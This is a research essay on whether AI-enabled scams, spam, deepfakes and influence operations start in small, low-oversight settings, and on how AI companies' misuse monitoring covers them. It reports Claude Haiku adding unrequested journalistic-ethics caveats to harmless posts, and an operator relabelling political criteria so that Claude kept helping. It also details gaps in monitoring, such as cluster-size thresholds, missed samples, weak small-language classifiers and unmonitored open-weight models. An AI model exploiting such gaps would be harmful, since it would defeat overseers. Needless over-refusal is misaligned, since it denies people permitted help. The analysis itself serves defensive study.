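The figures for the last two operations come from the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify. Both operations were very likely based in Cambodia. In False Witness, the scammers offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud, in return for upfront fees. They posed as American lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and used ChatGPT to translate their replies into "American English" and to make a fake New York bar membership card. OpenAI doesn't name the victims' country, but it was probably the United States, since a New York bar card would impress few people elsewhere.

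Date Bait is the only case in the table that targeted a less wealthy country. Its advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent men on to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200 (OpenAI gives $12,000, which seems to be a mistake). The operation employed Indonesian speakers, whose supervisors used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and Indonesian. The operation would have had to replace most of these workers before moving to the United States.

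The chatbot is the best candidate for a tactic tested in a low-oversight setting before being used elsewhere. OpenAI reported a partly automated romance scam in Indonesia in February 2026, and two months later thousands of fully automated personas were courting Americans. But nothing connects the gang in Cambodia behind the first operation with the app studio in China behind the second, and Anthropic had already found a Telegram bot in 2025 that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Scammers used golf to find American targets before Indonesian ones. The scam reported in 2025 approached American men through their posts about golf, and a year later Date Bait used "golf" as a keyword to target advertisements at rich Indonesians.

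## Generated spam on small platforms and in small languages

Some of the worst damage from machine-made text is in languages with very few speakers, even though spam is an unlikely form of misuse to begin in a small setting. Spam here means generated content that people post in bulk for money or attention. It needs a big audience because a spammer usually earns a fraction of a cent each time somebody sees a page or plays a song, whereas a fraudster can live off a handful of victims.

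### How spam earns money

Online services pay spammers in three main ways. Advertising networks and video platforms share advertising revenue with page and channel owners. Social media companies pay bonuses to creators whose posts attract many views or reactions. Streaming services pay royalties on plays. Search engines don't pay spammers directly, but they send readers to pages that carry advertisements or sell something.

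The profit from a single web article is roughly

v × r / 1,000 − c

where v is the number of views, r is the income per thousand views and c is the cost of making the article. Suppose that an English article gets 2,000 views at $5 per thousand, which brings in $10, and its Latvian version gets 100 views at $2 per thousand, which brings in 20 cents. If a writer charges $8 for each version, the English one makes $2 and the Latvian one loses $7.80. If a model produces each for a cent, they make $9.99 and 19 cents. Cheap generation makes Latvian spam profitable, but a spammer still earns about 50 times as much in English and has every reason to start there.

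Audiences also differ greatly in how much advertising revenue they bring in. Meta reported that in the last quarter of 2023, Facebook took in about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, $23 in Europe, $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific, and $4.50 in the rest of the world. Spammers' pay comes out of the same advertising money. Young people in the Macedonian town of Veles were already exploiting the difference in 2016, when they ran more than 100 websites about American politics. BuzzFeed News reported that some had tried left-leaning stories on American readers before finding that pro-Trump ones spread best.

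Streaming royalties favour large services for another reason. Services pool the money and divide it according to plays, so fake plays take income from real musicians, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. If R is the pool, T the number of real plays and F the number of fake ones, the fraudster receives

R × F / (F + T)

Suppose a large service has a pool of €1 million and 100 million real plays, and a small one has €10,000 and 1 million real plays. A million fake plays would earn about €9,900 on the large service, where they would make up about 1% of the total. On the small service they would earn €5,000 but make up half of all plays, so they would be easy to notice.

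### Pictures, emails and songs

Facebook's AI-image pages fit these incentives. In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein published a study of more than 100 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One post with an AI-generated image received 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed in the third quarter of 2023. Some pages sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, some tried to sell products that did not exist, and others only gathered followers. Facebook also recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages.

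The technology news site 404 Media reported in 2024 that many makers of such images lived in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, and that Meta's bonus programme was paying them. The makers learned from each other's online tutorials. This looks a little like a proving ground, in that people in lower-income countries were developing a technique that reached Americans, but they could post to a worldwide audience from the first day, because a picture of a sad veteran with a birthday cake needs no translation.

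Email spammers also test on the people they want to reach. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, examined hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails that predated ChatGPT, so the researchers could use them to measure their detectors' false-alarm rate. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam, but only about 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay.

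Most recipients of the spam analyzed in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the sample cannot show whether AI-generated spam became common earlier in Latvian inboxes. The senders appeared to be testing different wordings to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. The sample leaves out spam that Barracuda failed to detect, so if AI wording helps emails get through, the true share of spam generated by AI is higher than reported.

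Deezer, a music service much smaller than Spotify, received about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and 60,000 in January 2026, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

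A Deezer employee told Michigan Public (2025) that staff at first wondered whether the AI tracks belonged to a new niche genre. To find out, they removed the tracks from recommendations and looked at who still played them. About 70% of the plays were fraudulent. Deezer puts the figure for all of 2025 at up to 85%, and it pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fake. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of all plays.

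Most fake plays on Deezer in 2025 went to music that was not fully AI-generated. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of plays were fraudulent that year, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If AI tracks had 3% of plays and 85% of those were fake, they accounted for about 2.6 of those 8 percentage points, or roughly a third. If they had 1% of plays, they accounted for about a tenth.

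These fraudsters are unlikely to have practised on Deezer, because musicians usually upload through distributors, which can send the same track to Deezer, Spotify and Apple Music at once. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. Deezer has some of the best public figures because it built a detector early and publishes the results, so the dates in its records are when it detected the tracks.

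A fraudster can also stay unnoticed on a large platform. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina man with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on services including Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music. They said he collected more than $10 million in royalties by spreading the plays over so many songs that none stood out. This method would work badly on a small service, where the total number of plays would look suspicious.

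### Translated text in small languages

Machine translation has had a much larger effect on some small languages than on English. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. Their best-known figure, that 57.1% of these sentences existed in three or more languages, is a share of translated sentences only, though people often repeat it as a share of the whole web. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying web data had a translation.

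The evidence for machine translation is indirect but good. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic test of translation quality than those in two. These widely translated sentences were also more common in small languages. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation made up a large fraction of all web text in the small languages, although they could not calculate that fraction for the 36 smallest.

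To find out where the material came from, researchers looked up 100 English sentences that had been translated many times. Most were from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners, and the English showed no signs of having been translated. The articles apparently began in English and were then translated into small languages, probably to earn advertising income in each.

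The motive for these translations is less certain than their direction. The makers of another collection of web translations told the researchers that, in small languages, simple rules against common translation plug-ins removed most of what they had gathered. Sites can install these plug-ins for reasons other than spam, such as a hotel letting visitors read its page in Estonian. The data also came from 2017–2020, before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how spammers use chatbots.

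The effect of spam on a small language depends heavily on how little other text exists in it. Suppose that a spammer publishes 10,000 articles in English and uses software to translate them all into a small language. If people have written 100 million pages in English and 10,000 in the small language, spam makes up 0.01% of the English pages and 50% of those in the small language, a concentration 5,000 times as high.

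More recent research finds AI text spreading faster in English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages saved between January 2019 and August 2026 and corrected for its detectors' errors.

| Date | Lead of English-only pages over non-English pages |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | 0.6 percentage points |
| January 2025 | 6.5 percentage points |
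| August 2026 | 15.8 percentage points |

By the last date, language models had written or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. This is direct evidence against the idea that AI text generally spreads first in languages other than English. It doesn't rule out an early surge in a particular small language, because Visokay and colleagues grouped all other languages together, and a surge in Latvian can be obscured by the results for German and Japanese. The non-English estimate also relies on a single detector, since the other one caught only about 15% of AI text in a multilingual test.

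The same study supports the claim better when it compares websites by their links from important sites. On the sites with the fewest such links, which hardly anyone checks, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most prominent sites. But the study measures all AI text, and only some of it is spam. The obscure sites in the sample included a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and businesses like these may use AI for legitimate tasks such as tidying up a price list.

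### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Small Wikipedia editions suffer from bulk text even though nobody makes money from it directly, since Wikipedia carries no advertisements and pays no authors. Many of the people who add machine translations probably think they are helping, so most of this is not deliberate misuse. It is still a good test of what happens when people add large amounts of text with almost no oversight.

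In September 2025, a Wikimedia committee decided to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators had often produced nonsense, and the only active administrator had to find and delete it. The committee moved the remaining content to an incubator in case a community forms later.

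Other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review (2025) that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, contained some uncorrected machine translation. On the English Wikipedia, Princeton researchers found signs of AI in about 5% of nearly 3,000 articles created in August 2024. These figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that the small editions are very probably worse off.

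They were not the first, however, because a program had already used census data to write articles about most American towns for the English Wikipedia in 2002. The English edition also got stronger defences. Its editors introduced a fast way to delete AI-written articles in August 2025 and banned most AI-written content in March 2026. A tool that warns users when they paste in chatbot text became standard there on 24 September 2026 and in all other editions two weeks later. The warning is of limited use in an edition with no one to check the articles.

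Bad machine translations in a small language can also make later translation systems worse. Developers train these systems on text from the web, including pairs of sentences that seem to mean the same thing. If an earlier system wrote the Greenlandic half of a pair, the new system learns its mistakes as correct Greenlandic. A volunteer then uses the new system to write more Wikipedia articles, and developers collect those too. English has enough good text to outweigh the bad, but in a language with few speakers, Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text.

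Selecting training data automatically can make the problem worse. Thompson and colleagues found that a tool widely used to match sentences with their translations scored machine translations about 2.8 points higher than human ones, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring pairs will tend to keep machine translations. They warned that the resulting models could be less fluent and make up more content, but they did not train any to test this. They suggested filtering out sentences that exist in many languages, since people rarely translate material such as boating tips into languages like Estonian by hand.

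The damage to Greenlandic was therefore greater relative to the amount of text it received, and there was no sign that anyone was using it to practise for English. Spammers seeking advertising money had little reason to target it, because Google's main advertising programme for website owners supports only a few dozen languages.

### From a Reddit forum to Grok

Nonconsensual sexual images are the clearest case of AI abuse moving from a niche to the mainstream. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Others shared code and advice on a forum of the same name, and one soon released a program that required no coding.

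| Period | Where | Reported scale | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 to February 2018 | Reddit forum | About 90,000 subscribers | Reddit closed the forum |
| 2018 to May 2025 | MrDeepFakes, a specialist site | About 43,000 videos with 1.5 billion views | The site closed after losing a service provider |
| 2020 | A Telegram bot that "undressed" women in photographs | Images of more than 100,000 women | Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry |
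| August 2024 | Telegram channels in South Korea | About 220,000 members in one channel | South Korea outlawed possessing or watching such material |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok, the AI model built into X | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | Britain and the EU opened investigations; Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok |

Different groups produced these numbers. For example, the security company Sensity counted the women in the Telegram images, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated Grok's output from a sample. That estimate cannot separate images made without consent from the rest. X first limited Grok's image tools to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

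Each stage required less skill than the one before. Early forum members needed a powerful computer and many pictures of one person, which is partly why they chose celebrities. The Telegram bot needed only one photograph, so users could target a classmate or colleague, and on X they only had to reply to a woman's post with an instruction. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 43 online safety experts, who likewise said that generative AI makes harmful content easier to produce. It also weakens a standard defence against child abuse images, in which platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known pictures, because a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file.

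The news site Motherboard reported on the Reddit user's abuse almost immediately, in December 2017. The forum was a low-oversight setting mainly because its discovery had so few consequences. The United States had no federal law against publishing such images until May 2025, and platforms did not have to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request until a year later.

People with a shared interest also used the Reddit forum to improve a technique for their own use. An attacker testing a tactic for a bigger target has reason to keep it secret, but the forum's members published their methods and wanted other members to admire the results. There is no sign that they were preparing for a later campaign. When Reddit closed the forum, some of the activity was displaced to specialist sites.

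Somebody who watched that forum in early 2018 could still have learned what was coming, since the technique was getting easier every month and also worked on people who weren't celebrities. Tracking the forum's members would have been much less useful for predicting what happened on X. X's users did not need to have heard of the forum, because xAI, which then owned X, had given them the image-editing tool.

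## How AI companies monitor for misuse, and where small settings can slip through

AI companies can see what people ask their models to write, but whether this protects a small country depends on several checks. Most of these checks can work less well when the language has few speakers, there are few users, or the target is a village.

### From a request to a ban

Two sources from Anthropic describe most of the process: a web page called *Threat Intelligence*, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the company's tool for analysing large numbers of conversations. A typical case goes through these stages:

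1. The model may refuse. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, but a determined user can try again.
2. Classifiers read prompts and answers. They block some requests at once and flag others for review.
3. Account checks look for signs that one person runs many accounts, such as a shared payment card or internet address.
4. Clustering software sorts conversations by subject, which can expose a campaign even when every single conversation looks innocent.
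5. Tips arrive from intelligence partners, published research and the company's own enforcement staff.
6. Investigators read the flagged conversations, work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is.
7. The company bans the accounts, turns what it learned into new detection rules, and sometimes shares its findings with governments, other companies or the public.

Detection rules don't transfer well between companies. Kelley and colleagues note that defences against scams combine checks on content with checks on accounts, and that most are specific to one platform. A rule that one company writes after finding a Maltese network may not help the next company the network tries.

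Companies also base new rules on past cases, so they get better at finding the kinds of misuse they have already found. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, and the company then adjusted its classifiers to the behaviour of the riskiest users. If most past cases are in English, new rules will probably work best in English unless somebody checks them in other languages.

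### What the company sees and what it loses

An AI company can see users plan and draft posts, while a platform sees only the posts themselves. A user may name the intended audience, ask for twenty versions of a post, or paste in a report on how last week's posts did. The AI company's logs are also dated, so for as long as it keeps them, it can tell when a user first tried a tactic, information that most public evidence about testing lacks. For example, it could see that one account wrote in Latvian in March and in German in September.

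The company can't tell from the conversation whether anybody published, read or believed the post after the user copied it. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's basic limits. They add that Clio can't establish what a user intends, particularly if the user splits the work across several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did this with models from more than one company. A company that supplied only the translation would see a few harmless paragraphs.

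### Classifiers in small languages

Researchers usually rate safety classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (R, the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall scores 90 on a scale of 100. If its recall falls to 50%, it scores 64.

The best test for small languages is *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. An AI model wrote rules for answering each question, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. The researchers then translated everything into ten African languages and asked 15 models to spot the violations. These are the F1 scores of six of those models.

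| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, small | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, large | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

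The middle column is probably closest to practice, because an American company is likely to write its rules in English whatever language its users speak. In that column, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight safety model, lose 12 to 14 points. PolyGuard is the exception. It does slightly better in African languages, but only because it does so badly in English.

Averages also hide differences between small languages. When everything was in the local language, selected models misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, which is spoken in Malawi. The researchers dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because almost all the machine translations were unusable. Classifiers probably also struggle with a language that translation software handles this badly, so the published scores may leave out the worst cases.

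A moderate drop in a classifier's accuracy can greatly increase investigators' work, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 conversations are harmful. In English, the classifier catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so investigators read 68 conversations to find 18 real cases, or about four for each. In a small language, it catches 14 and wrongly flags 3%, so investigators read about 310 conversations to find 14 real cases, or about 22 for each. The company may also have only one person who can read that language.

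The UbuntuGuard figures warrant some caution. Native speakers checked only 20 translated samples in each of four languages, so some of the apparent classifier errors may be translation errors. The models tested are also ones anyone can download. Companies' in-house classifiers may be better, but outsiders can't test them in the same way.

Other benchmarks provide less evidence about small languages than their titles suggest. Translated test questions often lose local expressions and cultural meanings, so Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built those in *BabelSafe* directly from regional regulations in the original languages. However, its 13 language settings include only widely used languages, such as Arabic, Dutch and Korean. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 score of 86.1 for its own classifier across many languages. It also warns that a high English score can hide a sharp decline in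 other languages if developers have never tried the classifier in them.

Companies may be able to narrow the gap at fairly low cost. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups with similar properties, trains a classifier on one or two widely spoken languages from each group (13 in all), and applies it to the other 87. If this works well for Latvian, a company wouldn't need a large collection of harmful Latvian text, though it would still need Latvian speakers to test the classifier.

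### Groups too small to notice

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, groups conversations by subject. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two of English. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups the summaries whose lists are close together. Another model names each group, and the system then arranges the groups into broader categories. In a test on conversations that Claude had invented, Clio put 94% under the right subject, and its accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested, including Georgian and Armenian. On harmful subjects, accuracy across all the languages fell to 84%. Claude may also find the Georgian that real users write harder to follow than its own.

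When Anthropic uses Clio to research ordinary use, it protects privacy by deleting clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Clio's designers also treated information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people. A final check removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information.

The 2024 paper did not give the minimum sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private such systems are, mentions 50 conversations as an example. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which used the company's later system for analysing conversations, required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for a cluster of similar requests, but only 15 conversations and 5 accounts for figures on a whole country.

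If 12 accounts held 600 conversations about a council election in Malta, the cluster would exceed the 500-conversation minimum but would be dropped because it fell far short of the 250-account minimum. A network of 300 accounts with two conversations each would have the same total, and its cluster would be kept.

Newer designs keep a minimum cluster size and add stronger privacy guarantees. *Urania* (2025) argues that Clio's protection relies on rules of thumb, and proposes a version with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) adds a random number to each cluster's size and omits any cluster whose total is below 50. In its runs, which sorted 2,000 records into ten clusters, a subject needed roughly 2.5% of all records to appear. The random number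 makes this cutoff slightly inexact. With a privacy setting of 0.5 (an invented value), a cluster of 45 records would appear about 5% of the time and one of 55 about 97% of the time.

Anthropic doesn't apply these limits when it looks for abuse, where they would hide small campaigns. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations skip both the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and that a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. The sample for the economic report even left out conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible violations.

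Even in safety work, misuse may need to reach a certain volume before Clio detects it, because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations and can miss rare ones. It sorts conversations into a set number of groups, so a handful of unusual ones may end up inside a larger group. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because attackers could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

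Naming the groups can hide a small campaign further. The model that names a cluster reads a random sample of 50 summaries. If six conversations from a Maltese campaign sit in a cluster of 500 about local politics, each has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, and the chance that the model sees none of them is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Even if it is shown one or two, it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster. The summaries also leave out proper nouns, so a Maltese candidate may appear only as "a local politician". Authorised staff can open the original conversations, but first they need a reason to pick that cluster.

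Filtering conversations by subject before clustering them solves much of this problem, and Anthropic did this for the 2024 US elections. A model picked out every conversation in a sample that related to American politics or voting. Clio then clustered only those, and staff reviewed the results. With the same search for Malta, the six conversations might be among 20 instead of 500, which would make them hard to overlook.

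An AI company could probably afford to check for misuse around an election in Malta. At the paper's prices, summarising 100,000 conversations cost $45, so searching 10 million for the few about Malta would have cost about $4,500. But somebody has to know that Malta is voting, order the search and read the results, whereas staff would already know about a US presidential election.

### Which cases come first

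Companies can't investigate every alarm, so they have to rank them. Guru and colleagues, for example, have published a score for cyber misuse that runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three parts: how dangerous the user is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added the parts instead of multiplying them so that a case would stay visible even if one part was zero, as when someone has built working malware but has no known victim.

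Adding the scores instead of multiplying them helps small settings. Suppose a village campaign scores 5 for the user, 25 for the model's contribution and 2 for impact, while a national campaign scores 20, 25 and 25. With addition, the village campaign gets 32 points and the national campaign gets 70. With multiplication, the village campaign would get 250 and the national campaign 12,500, or fifty times as much. But if investigators only have time for cases that total more than 50 by addition, they still won't review the village campaign.

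Ranking cases by reach puts small places at a disadvantage, because a village-level campaign can persuade everyone it was meant to persuade and still stay in the lowest categories of the Breakout Scale. Ranking by novelty would make the first trial of a new method stand out however few people it reached, though a familiar trick in a small town would score low on both measures. A company would therefore give more weight to novelty if it wanted early warning of new tactics, and more to reach if it wanted to prevent the most harm this month.

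Guru and colleagues' data are also evidence against ranking by how busy or skilled a user seems. The number of techniques an account used and the user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.27 and 0.28). But all 832 accounts had already lost access, so the data don't cover cases the company never opened.

### Local knowledge

An investigator may open the right conversation and still see nothing wrong with it. For example, a user might request a letter to a local newspaper from parents worried about the closure of a primary school. The letter contains no insults or obvious falsehoods, and is deceptive only because the school closed six years ago, or because the "parents' association" shares an address with a candidate. An investigator in San Francisco might never find out what a reader in the town would quickly notice.

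Models have similar trouble. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio's summaries can misread slang, sarcasm and recent news. Abdullahi and colleagues found that even when everything was in English, the error rate was highest for politics and government, at 6.5%, compared with 5.3% for education. The difference is small, but it fits their explanation that political cases depend more on local norms.

Outside tips can supply the missing knowledge, as Clemson University's did in the Rwandan case. But few tips come from places with few journalists and researchers, where the companies most need the help.

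### When the model refuses

When a model refuses to write propaganda, it protects a small country even if no investigator is watching. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how often 17 models refuse, using claims from real propaganda. The researchers' software collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts tied to Russia, China and Iran. It selects 50 claims that would do serious harm if people believed them, leaving out any that a fact-check has rated true. The researchers use four prompts to ask each model for social media content that supports a claim, and another model judges the answer. A model counts as complying if its answer preserves the claim or makes it worse.

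In the July 2026 results, compliance ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Within each company's lineup, larger models were not consistently safer.

To find out why some models complied less, the researchers also tried 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded criticisms of China.

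| Model | Propaganda claims | Harmless claims | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Part of Claude Haiku's low rate comes from general caution about politics. It often added advice on journalistic ethics even to harmless posts, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both Chinese, wrote about harmless subjects but seldom about China's failings, so political censorship explains some of their refusals. Ministral 14B wrote nearly anything, and in 62% of its answers to propaganda prompts, it made the claim worse, for example by inventing details.

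General caution about political posts may protect small countries better than recognition of particular falsehoods. A model that has learned to recognise Russian stories about Ukraine may miss a lie about a Maltese mayor, whereas caution about all political posts will also cover a Maltese council race. However, this caution also means that honest Maltese candidates get less help.

All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues think compliance would probably be higher in other languages. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, found some support for this when they tested the model by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). They treated Serbian as the language with little training data. The model warned users about harmful health advice in every language except Serbian. It also refused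 requests about weapons less often in Serbian, though its answers added nothing to what is already on the web.

Their test of influence operations was more reassuring. The testers tried to produce fake biographies of journalists, social media posts and short articles in several smaller languages, but free online detectors of AI text recognised all of them. However, the report doesn't give a false alarm rate. A detector that labels most Serbian text as AI-generated would pass this test, but it would not help a Serbian newspaper.

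### Use that no company monitors

This monitoring does not cover open-weight models that people download. Apertus users only have to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the model. The most compliant models in InfoOps Bench, the three Ministral models and Google's Gemma 4, can also be downloaded, so an operator who runs them at home faces no such monitoring and few refusals.

Small language models are good enough for some propaganda. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) used ordinary consumer hardware to run four small models with eight political personas, such as an aggressive far-right one and an empathetic moderate one, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. The models stayed in character, and the persona description mattered more than the choice of model. Their replies became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument.

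The study has weaknesses as evidence about small settings. Olejnik used one of the four models to grade all the answers, including its own, and measured consistency instead of persuasion. The models wrote only in English. Small open-weight models may be much worse in Latvian, which would push a foreign operator back towards the monitored models of large companies. But CopyCop published in Swahili with an open-weight model.

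Monitoring works only partly when access is resold or stolen, because the company still receives the prompts but connects them with the wrong person. Tamkin and colleagues mention accounts that were reselling Claude without permission. A reseller's account mixes the requests of all its customers, so ten posts about a Maltese election may appear among thousands of unrelated tasks. A stolen access key makes a stranger look like an established business. Anthropic describes a stolen key that criminals used for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

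Anthropic also excludes some legitimate customers from monitoring by Clio, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed by contract not to keep. A political consultancy is unlikely to get such a contract, but a large software supplier that serves political consultancies might.

### Signals that do not depend on language

In the companies' defense, investigators can spot automated activity without reading Latvian. Someone who sends 200 near-identical requests in an hour, or moves to a new account after each ban, shows the same pattern in any language. Clio detected one abusive network because many accounts shared a complex prompt structure. Olejnik suggests that an account that stays perfectly in character everywhere may also be automated, since real people's tone varies with the subject. He therefore recommends detecting coordination over restricting access to models.

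Behavioural signals work well when language is the obstacle, but less well when the campaign is small. A national campaign may need thousands of posts. A campaign aimed at a village might need 40 in three weeks, or about two a day, and an estate agent who uses a chatbot to write advertisements will easily exceed that. The operator needs only one account and never has to switch to another. Behavioural signals also produce false alarms, since marketing agencies send prompts in batches too. Telling an agency from a propagandist takes local knowledge, which the signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

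These signals work best against the kind of actor the proving-ground claim describes. Somebody testing a method has to produce many versions, compare the results and return later with a new version for another country. On a monitored model, each of those steps leaves a record, and an investigator can recognise the pattern even when the posts are in a language they can't read, such as Latvian. Somebody who only wants to win a village election leaves fewer records, because they can write a few posts and stop.

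## What AI companies' published cases show about coverage

AI companies catch some campaigns aimed at small places. Between February and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described 18 influence operations that had used their models, nine each. The count is a little arbitrary, because Anthropic treats the work of three Iranian institutions as one case while OpenAI lists two similar Chinese clusters separately. But these cases are the best public evidence of what misuse monitoring detects.

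### Anthropic's nine influence cases

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on nine operations, describing who ran each one and how Anthropic found it. For all but one, it also rated how far the content spread, using the Breakout Scale.

| Who ran it | Audience | Language | How Anthropic found it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator | Central African Republic | Not stated | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
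| French advertising agency | Six continents, mainly the US, Brazil, France and DR Congo | About 20 | Own investigation | Two |
| Turkish technology company | Malaysia | Not stated | Own detection systems | Two |
| People working for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, RT's viewers worldwide | Russian, Spanish, English | Own detection systems | Not stated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iran and abroad | Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English | Own investigation | Three |
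| One person in Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | Bengali | Own investigation | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Mostly Persian | Own investigation | Two |
| One person, probably in Kenya | Kenya | Not stated | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| A person linked to UAE officials | UN human rights bodies, social media users | Not stated | Own investigation | Three |

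Five of the nine published cases were aimed wholly or partly at audiences in countries with little oversight, namely the Central African Republic, DR Congo, Malaysia, Bangladesh and Kenya. These cases show that misuse monitoring can detect activity aimed at audiences outside large countries.

A difference of one category means little. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no sign that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. That sounds more like Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. Anthropic gave that rating to the MEK network, which also used several platforms.

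The Category Four rating for the Central African case also needs context, because the operator had a mainstream outlet from the start, whereas most influence operators have to persuade an editor. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Other local news outlets also carried the material, which is better evidence that it spread than its use by Radio Lengo Songo.

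Much of this operator's work was office administration. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The operation did the scoring itself, then asked Claude to recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. But Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

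### Fake news for villages

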